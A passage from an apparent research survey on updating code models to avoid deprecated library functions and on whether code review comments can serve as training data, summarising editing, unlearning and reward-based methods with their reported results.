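Model editing changes a model's parameters to correct one piece of knowledge while leaving the rest alone. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. AdaLoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and gives more of them to the more important layers, was the best at teaching new functions. But it also changed which function the models chose in about half of their completions of unrelated code.

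Their improved version, AdaLoRA-L, limits the edit to certain layers. It first gives each layer i a score for each deprecated function:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

L is the loss on the tokens of the new function's name, and the sum runs over the layer's n parameters wᵢⱼ. A high score means small changes to the layer would strongly affect whether the model writes the new name. Layers that score high for every function presumably hold general knowledge, so the method leaves them unchanged and edits the layers that score high only for the function in question.

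Before editing, the models almost never wrote the new function for the chosen prompts. Afterwards, they wrote it for 98% to 99% of the prompts used for editing and in 74% to 84% of other code where they had used the same deprecated function. In unrelated code, they chose the same function as before in 80% to 88% of completions.

Lin and colleagues conclude that AdaLoRA-L gets the arguments right more often than ReplaceAPI, but this advantage seems to come from memorising the answers. The edited model had trained on the programmer's lines for the prompts used for editing. On those prompts, its whole line matched the programmer's in 64% to 92% of cases, compared with 13% to 23% for ReplaceAPI. On other code that needed the same functions, AdaLoRA-L matched in 10% to 21% of cases and ReplaceAPI in 14% to 23%.

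### Unlearning the old function

Unlearning methods lower the probability of an unwanted output and don't have to specify what should replace it, so they can use notices that name no replacement. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* that unlearning also suits code completion better than editing does, since the best continuation may be a function the notice doesn't mention.

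They compared eight methods on three small models. For each model, they collected code where it wrote a deprecated function in at least one of five attempts, then used half for training and half for testing. The best method overall was gradient difference, which in its simplest form minimises

L = log p(deprecated completion | context) − log p(retained completion | context)

The retained completion is one of the model's own, containing the non-deprecated function that it wrote most often in the same place. Without the second term the method is called gradient ascent. The first term has no lower limit, so on its own it can go on changing the model long after the deprecated call has become rare. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code that it had not trained on:

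| | Completions with the deprecated function | Completions with its replacement | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 51.2% |
| Training on random answers | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.7% | 86.2% | 4.3% |

Training on random answers removed the deprecated calls by destroying the model's ability to program, so a low rate of deprecated calls doesn't by itself show that a method worked. Gradient difference removed most of them without that damage, but it didn't reliably teach the model the replacements. StarCoder2's rate of deprecated calls fell from 28.1% to 3.8%, but its use of the replacements rose only from 14.5% to 15.1%.

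The result for AdaLoRA-L contradicts the paper that introduced the method. Lin and colleagues reported there that the same Qwen model's HumanEval score hardly changed, from 46.9% to 46.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues found an average fall of about 90% across their three models. Three researchers worked on both studies. The number of edits probably explains the difference, since Lin and colleagues report the time and memory needed for each single edit, while Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to editing at large scale. If so, the method may be safe for correcting one function but unsuitable for applying a library's whole change log.

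Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, tried to get more replacements out of unlearning. Their method, CURE, takes an existing unlearning loss and adds

L_ctr = −log σ(ā(new) − ā(old))

where ā is the average log-probability per token of the completion with the new or the old function. The term is small when the new version is much more probable than the old one. It resembles the preference methods for fix pairs, except that it has no mask and covers the whole completion.

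On the code used for unlearning, StarCoder2-3B originally wrote the deprecated function in 57.4% of completions and its replacement in 7.2%. With PROD, an existing method that takes probability away from the old function's tokens and spreads it over the alternatives, the model wrote the deprecated function in 11.7% of completions, the replacement in 18.6%, and neither in the other 69.7%. With CURE's extra term, it wrote the deprecated function in 4.2% and the replacement in 51.6%.

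Tran and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minor. StarCoder2's first-attempt score on HumanEval fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, a drop of about a sixth. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell much less, from 41.8% to 40.4%. There was also less room for improvement on current code, because the four models tested wrote deprecated functions in only 5% to 11% of completions before unlearning.

The most useful notices for a finished model are those published after its training data ends, but these were harder to apply. After gradient difference, 16.0% of StarCoder2's completions still contained the deprecated function if its deprecation came after the model's cutoff, compared with 3.5% if it came earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rates were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a corpus collected before a notice shows the old function only as normal, valid code. The later groups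 contained three and seven functions, so one or two difficult functions could account for much of the gap.

### Projects that stay on an old version

All these evaluations treat the old function as wrong, although a project on PyTorch 1.8 still needs `torch.lstsq()`. Editing and unlearning change the model for everyone who uses it, including that project's developers.

CURE may cause the most trouble for projects that still use an old library version, because most of its training prompts come from code that used the old function. Before training, the model tended to complete such code with the old call, which a project on version 1.8 needs. After training, it tends to write the new call or something else. The fall in old calls from 57.4% to 4.2% counts as a success in the experiment, but some of the new completions would fail in the projects the prompts came from.

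ReplaceAPI could account for a project's library version by adding a version column to its list. If the entry for `torch.lstsq` applied only from version 1.9, a program could read the project's requirements and leave the call alone on 1.8. ReCode can use the notes for whichever version the project has. However, every ReCode training example goes from an old version to a newer one, so the model might learn to update code that should stay as it is. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

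Models from 2024 and 2025 were poor at writing code for a stated version without such help. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a benchmark of 116 version-specific Python problems on which GPT-4o solved 39.9%, even with ten attempts at each. On a later edition of the benchmark, the leading models of the time scored 48% to 51%. The paper also notes that such tests always supply the version, although a model starting a new project has to choose one itself. If it chooses an old release, the old function may be correct, but the project may also get that release's known vulnerabilities.

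*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) gave two scores to programs written for a specified version. The lenient score accepted deprecated functions if the program worked, and the strict score did not. With retrieval, which adds that version's documentation to the prompt, the two scores differed by only 3.66 percentage points. A trained alternative that divides the model into specialised parts had the highest strict score for updating old code, 50.0%, but its lenient score was 80.5%. Nearly two in five of its working programs therefore relied on deprecated functions, although the study describes this result as strong control over deprecated usage.

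### Supplying the documentation instead

Documentation in the prompt can be current when it is used and match the installed version, but it is unclear how well models follow it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, using 270 real changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. The models' training data mostly ended before then. Only 45 of the changes were deprecations or removals, while the rest altered existing functions or added new ones.

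When the prompt had only a short description of the change, 74.6% of the programs used the updated function and 42.6% of those ran, so about 32% of all programs used the function and ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Asking the models to reason first or to check their work afterwards added about 11 points, and the check contributed more.

Most failures had causes other than calling the old function. Among programs that failed to use the update, 16.4% called the old function, while 42.1% left the new one out. Among those that used the update and crashed, passing the wrong parameters was a common cause. Some of these models were weak at programming in general, and stronger ones should make better use of the documentation they receive. In the ReCode experiment, which also put the documentation in the prompt, models with 32 billion parameters solved 76% to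 78% of the tasks before the experiment's training.

Training still has advantages for autocompletion, where there is little time to look anything up and every extra line in the prompt costs money. For most other uses, the evidence favours keeping the facts about each function outside the model. Maintainers can reverse a decision, as PyTorch's did, and correcting a document is much easier than correcting a model. ReCode suggests a sensible approach, which is to train the model to follow update notes in general and put the relevant notes in the prompt.

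Coding agents in 2026 can search the documentation, run the code and read the warnings. No study seems to have measured how often they still leave deprecated calls in their code. The experiments above used small or older models that wrote an answer without running it, so their rates are probably higher than a current agent's.

How much an agent learns from running code depends on how the library treats old calls. He and Xiao ran the old calls on successive releases. For 68.6% of the functions, the old call still worked after the deprecation was announced, so an agent that only checks whether its tests pass would miss the deprecation. The other calls stopped working in the release that announced the deprecation or earlier. The study's counts also imply that at least 73% of the old calls had stopped working by August 2025, so code that passes today may fail after an upgrade.

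Warnings can fill that gap if they reach the agent. By default, Python hides a `DeprecationWarning` unless the call is in the main script, so the agent may have to turn the warnings on or use a type checker that reads the newer deprecation marker. Either way, the result depends on the project's installed version. On PyTorch 1.8, `torch.lstsq()` runs without a deprecation warning and `torch.linalg.lstsq()` fails immediately, so an agent that tries both will find the one that works.

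## Are code review comments usable as training signal?

Review comments can train models, but researchers have mostly used them to train models that write review comments. In the dataset behind most of this work, a third to a half of the comments are poor examples for that purpose. Few review comments concern security, and hardly anyone has tested whether training on review comments helps a model write better code in its first draft.

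### One record, three tasks

Suppose a developer opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project's main code) that adds the invoice function. A reviewer writes "This is injectable, use a placeholder" beside the query, and the developer replaces the formatted string. The review record then contains the proposed change, the comment and the revised code.

Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, describe the tasks that such records support:

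- **Comment generation:** the model reads the change and writes the comment.
- **Code refinement:** the model reads the change and the comment and writes the revised code.
- **Quality estimation:** the model reads the change and predicts whether it is good enough to merge.

Most studies use CodeReviewer, a dataset of about 176,600 records from public GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Collecting the comments is easy, but linking each one to its revision takes some guesswork. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the latest edit to the commented code within the same pull request as the revision. That edit can include unrelated changes, just as a fix commit can.

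### Approval is a weak label

Quality estimation needs the least data, since every pull request was either merged or not. But a merge is weak evidence that a change is secure. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep on projects before and after 675 security-related changes by AI coding agents. Of these changes, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new finding. Maintainers merged many of these anyway, and often rejected changes for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests. Semgrep's findings aren't proven vulnerabilities, and over a third concerned slow text-search patterns, but a model trained on these decisions would learn much more about project routine than about security.

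A model can learn even less from the absence of an objection. As with incomplete vulnerability labels, if reviewers notice only a few of the flaws, the changes they don't object to are hardly safer than average. The "reviewed" tag considered earlier would therefore have to mean that somebody looked for vulnerabilities, not just approved the change.

### Comments that the change can't explain

Comment generation assumes that the changed lines contain enough information to produce the comment, and that the comment is worth producing. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, checked both assumptions on 383 random pairs from CodeReviewer's training set. Two reviewers asked of each comment whether it was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the change alone. They rejected 184 of them (48%):

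| Reason | Pairs | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Requests no action | 98 | 26% |
| Depends on information outside the change | 61 | 16% |
| Meaning is unclear | 25 | 7% |

More than half of the comments that requested no action were questions. Many were sensible to ask a colleague, so Centellas-Claros and colleagues prefer to call the pairs "misaligned" rather than noisy.

Some comments that depend on outside information may be excellent. A reviewer who knows the project may rightly object to code that looks harmless on its own, just as a function may be vulnerable only because of how its callers use it. Training on such a comment without that context teaches the model to guess. Deleting the example would avoid this, but adding the missing code would keep a useful example. Centellas-Claros and colleagues recommend adding such context, along with earlier comments in the discussion, and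 letting the model decline to comment when it still has too little information.

The researchers did not rebuild the dataset or retrain a model, so the benefit of these changes is unknown. They tested whether a language model could find the bad pairs if its instructions described the categories. On their own sample, with only the comment as input, adding the descriptions lowered GPT-3.5's F1 for suitable pairs from 0.65 to 0.63 and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.41 to 0.55, the same score as random labeling. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

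### Filtering the comments

In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) did retrain models on cleaned data. They first judged 270 CodeReviewer comments by hand and found 172 (64%) valid, meaning they clearly asked for an improvement to the code. They counted "Why do we have this flag?" as noise. They rejected 36% of the comments, compared with 48% in the later study. Much of the gap is probably due to the 61 comments in the later study that depended on outside information. Without them, the later figure would be 32%.

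Language models then sorted the whole training set into valid and noisy comments. In the hand-checked sample, GPT-3.5 kept 63 of the 172 valid comments and 11 of the 98 noisy ones, which raised the valid share to 85% but discarded most of the valid comments. Llama 3 kept more of both kinds. Both models generally sorted better when given the comment without the code, so the filter depends on how a comment is worded and can't establish whether it is correct.

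Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small review model, also called CodeReviewer, on each version of the data. They measured its output with BLEU, which scores overlap in wording with the human comment from 0 to 100, and rated 100 comments from each main version for how much information they gave the developer:

| Training data | Comments | BLEU, all tests | BLEU, valid human comments | Information (1–5) |
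|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 3.44 |
| Random third | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | – |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 4.27 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 4.08 |

The random third is a control that the Semgrep filtering experiment lacked. It shows that the improvement came from which comments the filter kept, not from the smaller dataset. The strict filter also did best, which fits the earlier calculation that keeping bad examples does more harm than discarding good ones.

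The BLEU gains are under one point, however. The gain in information is larger, but partly because the rating scale gives low marks to comments that only ask for clarification, and the filter had removed such comments from training. Liu and colleagues did not rate whether the comments were correct, because judging that often requires more context than the code change provides.

A gentler option is to trust some reviewers more than others. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposed training methods that use each reviewer's history of writing and reviewing code as a sign of the quality of their comments.

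### Rewriting the comments

Filtering loses data, so another group rewrote the comments instead. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduced CuREV, a version of the CodeReviewer data in which Llama 3.1 rephrased every comment to be clear, short and polite. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) then introduced CuREV+, which keeps 92,894 good comments unchanged and rewrites the other 77,824. Both versions drop 5,895 comments judged irrelevant, such as "This is gross".

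A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder was fine-tuned separately on 15,000 comments from each version. BLEU was 7.71 with the original comments, 11.26 with CuREV and 11.05 with CuREV+. These scores aren't really comparable, because each model had to match comments in the style it had trained on. About three quarters of the comments in CuREV begin with "Consider", so a model can raise its score just by starting the same way.

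The revision test is fairer. An untrained copy of the model received 20,000 changes with each version of the comments and tried to write the revised code. Its output exactly matched the developer's revision 408 times with the original comments, 445 times with CuREV and 463 times with CuREV+. CuREV+ therefore produced 13% more matches than the original comments, but this raised the match rate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

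Rewriting can also change what the reviewer meant. In one published example, a reviewer complained about ID numbers and asked whether an invalid one should be −1 or 0. The CuREV version advises returning 0, while the CuREV+ version suggests a more explicit value or an exception. The reviewer had recommended none of these, so the advice came from Llama. Across the dataset, the share of comments that give instructions rose from 63% to over 90%, which suggests that many questions were rewritten as instructions. This could be harmful for security, because a reviewer's doubt about a check could become a recommendation to remove it.

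### CoRAL's two rewards

All these methods train a model to reproduce one particular comment, although a reviewer could word the same advice in many ways. CoRAL, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues built on the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, uses reinforcement learning to avoid this. The model first learns from human comments in the ordinary way. It then writes its own, and each one earns

r = R − λ · KL

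where R is the reward for the comment and the KL term is a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the model might find meaningless text that happens to score well.

One version of R measures how closely the comment resembles the human one in meaning. A separate model converts each comment into a list of numbers, a and b, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

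R = a · b / (|a| |b|)

In the other version, a second CodeLlama, trained for code refinement, receives the change with the generated comment and writes a revision. The reward is higher the closer this revision is to the one the developer made. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured closeness either by the second model's loss or by CrystalBLEU, a form of BLEU adapted to code.

The invoice function shows why rewarding a comment for helping a second model fix the code measures usefulness better than rewarding its resemblance to a human comment. "This query isn't injectable, so don't use a placeholder" is wrong, but it could earn a fairly high resemblance reward because it shares its subject and most of its words with the human comment. "Pass the title separately from the SQL" looks quite different but would lead the second model to the right code. A vague complaint that the query "looks risky"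 might also score well on resemblance without telling the second model what to change.

| Training | Median BLEU | Average reward before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Human comments only | 7.05 | – |
| Reward for resemblance | 7.68 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Reward for revision, by loss | 7.31 | 0.69 → 0.68 (lower is better) |
| Reward for revision, by CrystalBLEU | 8.67 | 0.77 → 0.84 |

Using CrystalBLEU to reward the code revision that a comment led to brought the comments closer to the human wording than rewarding resemblance directly. Perhaps comments that lead to the right edit have to name the same functions and variables that the reviewer named. OpenAI's o3-mini rated CoRAL's comment more useful in 70% of 1,000 pairs and the original model's in 25%. It agreed with a human judge on 76 of 100 pairs. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran this test only on the CrystalBLEU version, so it doesn't show that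 rewarding revision gives more useful comments than rewarding resemblance.

CoRAL's reward still depends on what one developer happened to do, and nobody runs the revised code, unlike in the experiments that used working exploits as rewards. CoRAL can therefore penalise a model for finding a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer had overlooked the injectable query and asked only for a clearer variable name, a generated comment about placeholders would lead to a revision unlike the developer's and receive a lower reward than a comment about the name.

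*Sphinx* (2026) takes a related approach. It bases its training data on verifiable code changes and rewards a comment for covering the items on a checklist, with an adjustment for length. The checklist should make the reward easier to interpret, but it would presumably omit flaws that never led to a code change.

### How often reviewers mention security

Estimates of the share of code review comments that concern security range from 0.14% to 4%. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, searched 432,585 comments from four projects, two in the cloud platform OpenStack and two in Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Their 122 keywords matched 20,995 comments, and they read these and found that 614 concerned security, or 0.14% of all the comments searched. Zhao and colleagues instead read a random sample of 3,727 comments from other projects and found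 151 about security, or 4.05%. They also cite 1% for Chromium.

The search method accounts for some of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues tried a similar keyword search on their own sample, it found only 12.6% of the security comments. If the search by Yu and colleagues missed the same proportion, the true share of security comments in their projects would be about 1.1%. The definition also matters, because Zhao and colleagues' instructions to their classifiers included "stability issues" as well as security.

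Reviewers mostly noticed memory and concurrency flaws. Yu and colleagues classified reviewers' 539 security comments and found 210 about race conditions, 123 about crashes and none about SQL injection. These four projects may offer few chances for injection, so the absence of such comments doesn't show that reviewers overlook it. Still, a model trained on these comments would get many examples of warnings about threads but no injection warnings like the one on the invoice query.

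### How often they are right, and how often ignored

No study in this group tested whether the flaws reviewers reported were real. Zhao and colleagues write that 84% of a sample of their security comments correspond to real vulnerabilities, but they mean that these comments fit a CWE type, and a mistaken warning about SQL injection would also fit one.

Developers' responses give some indirect evidence. In the study by Yu and colleagues, developers resolved 355 of the 539 reported flaws (66%) and left 161 (30%) unresolved. The outcome of the rest was unclear. Abandoning the whole change counted as resolving the flaw. Of the unresolved flaws, 64 had no stated reason. In 44 cases somebody thought the flaw wasn't worth fixing yet, and in 33 the developer disagreed with the reviewer. A disagreement doesn't show who was right. For example, the commenters who defended the file server gist were wrong.

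A reviewer's warning can still be a good label when the developer merges the code without fixing it. If the developer agrees that the flaw exists but postpones the repair, the comment marks a specific line as faulty and is better evidence than the merge, which would lead a curator to treat that line as approved. If the developer disputes the flaw, the curator would do better to test the code or leave it unlabeled.

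Developers resolved 81% of the flaws for which reviewers proposed a specific solution, compared with 60% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem. Comments that only pointed out a problem made up 39% of the security comments, and cleaning methods may well discard them. A comment such as "this could overflow" doesn't ask for a change, so a strict filter could classify it as noise. Anyone who cleans review data for security training should probably set these comments aside before filtering.

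Models trained on general review data also do poorly on security comments. Zhao and colleagues tested several on a benchmark drawn from SeRe, their collection of 6,732 security reviews. The highest BLEU score was 3.67. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 came closer to the human comments in meaning but not in wording. Current models would probably do better. A low score also doesn't always mean a bad comment, because a model may find a different flaw from the one the reviewer mentioned.

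### Training models that write code

Few experiments use review comments to train code-writing models. The closest task is code refinement. For example, CoRAL's second model learned to write revised code from a source file, a change and a comment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used it only to score comments, so they didn't report whether training made its code better or safer.

Even a good refinement model needs someone to supply the comment. It learns to write placeholders when a reviewer asks for them, which is different from writing them unprompted. To improve the first draft, training would have to omit the comment from the prompt and make the revised code more probable than the original, as the methods for fix pairs do. No published experiment seems to have done this with review comments about security. *AIDev* (2026), a study of pull requests by coding agents, lists two related open questions: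 how far agents address review comments, and how their failures could improve training.

There may be enough data to try training on code review comments. If developers resolved two thirds of the flaws in SeRe, as they did in OpenStack and Qt, SeRe would contain about 4,400 revisions, several times the 803 pairs in SVEN's training set. Many would need checking, and SeRe covers only C, C++, C#, Java and Go. But a review comment is attached to particular lines, so it could help separate the repair from unrelated edits, the step where labels from CVE records most often fail. Researchers could train one model on the security revisions and another on an equal number of ordinary ones, then attack the new programs each model writes.
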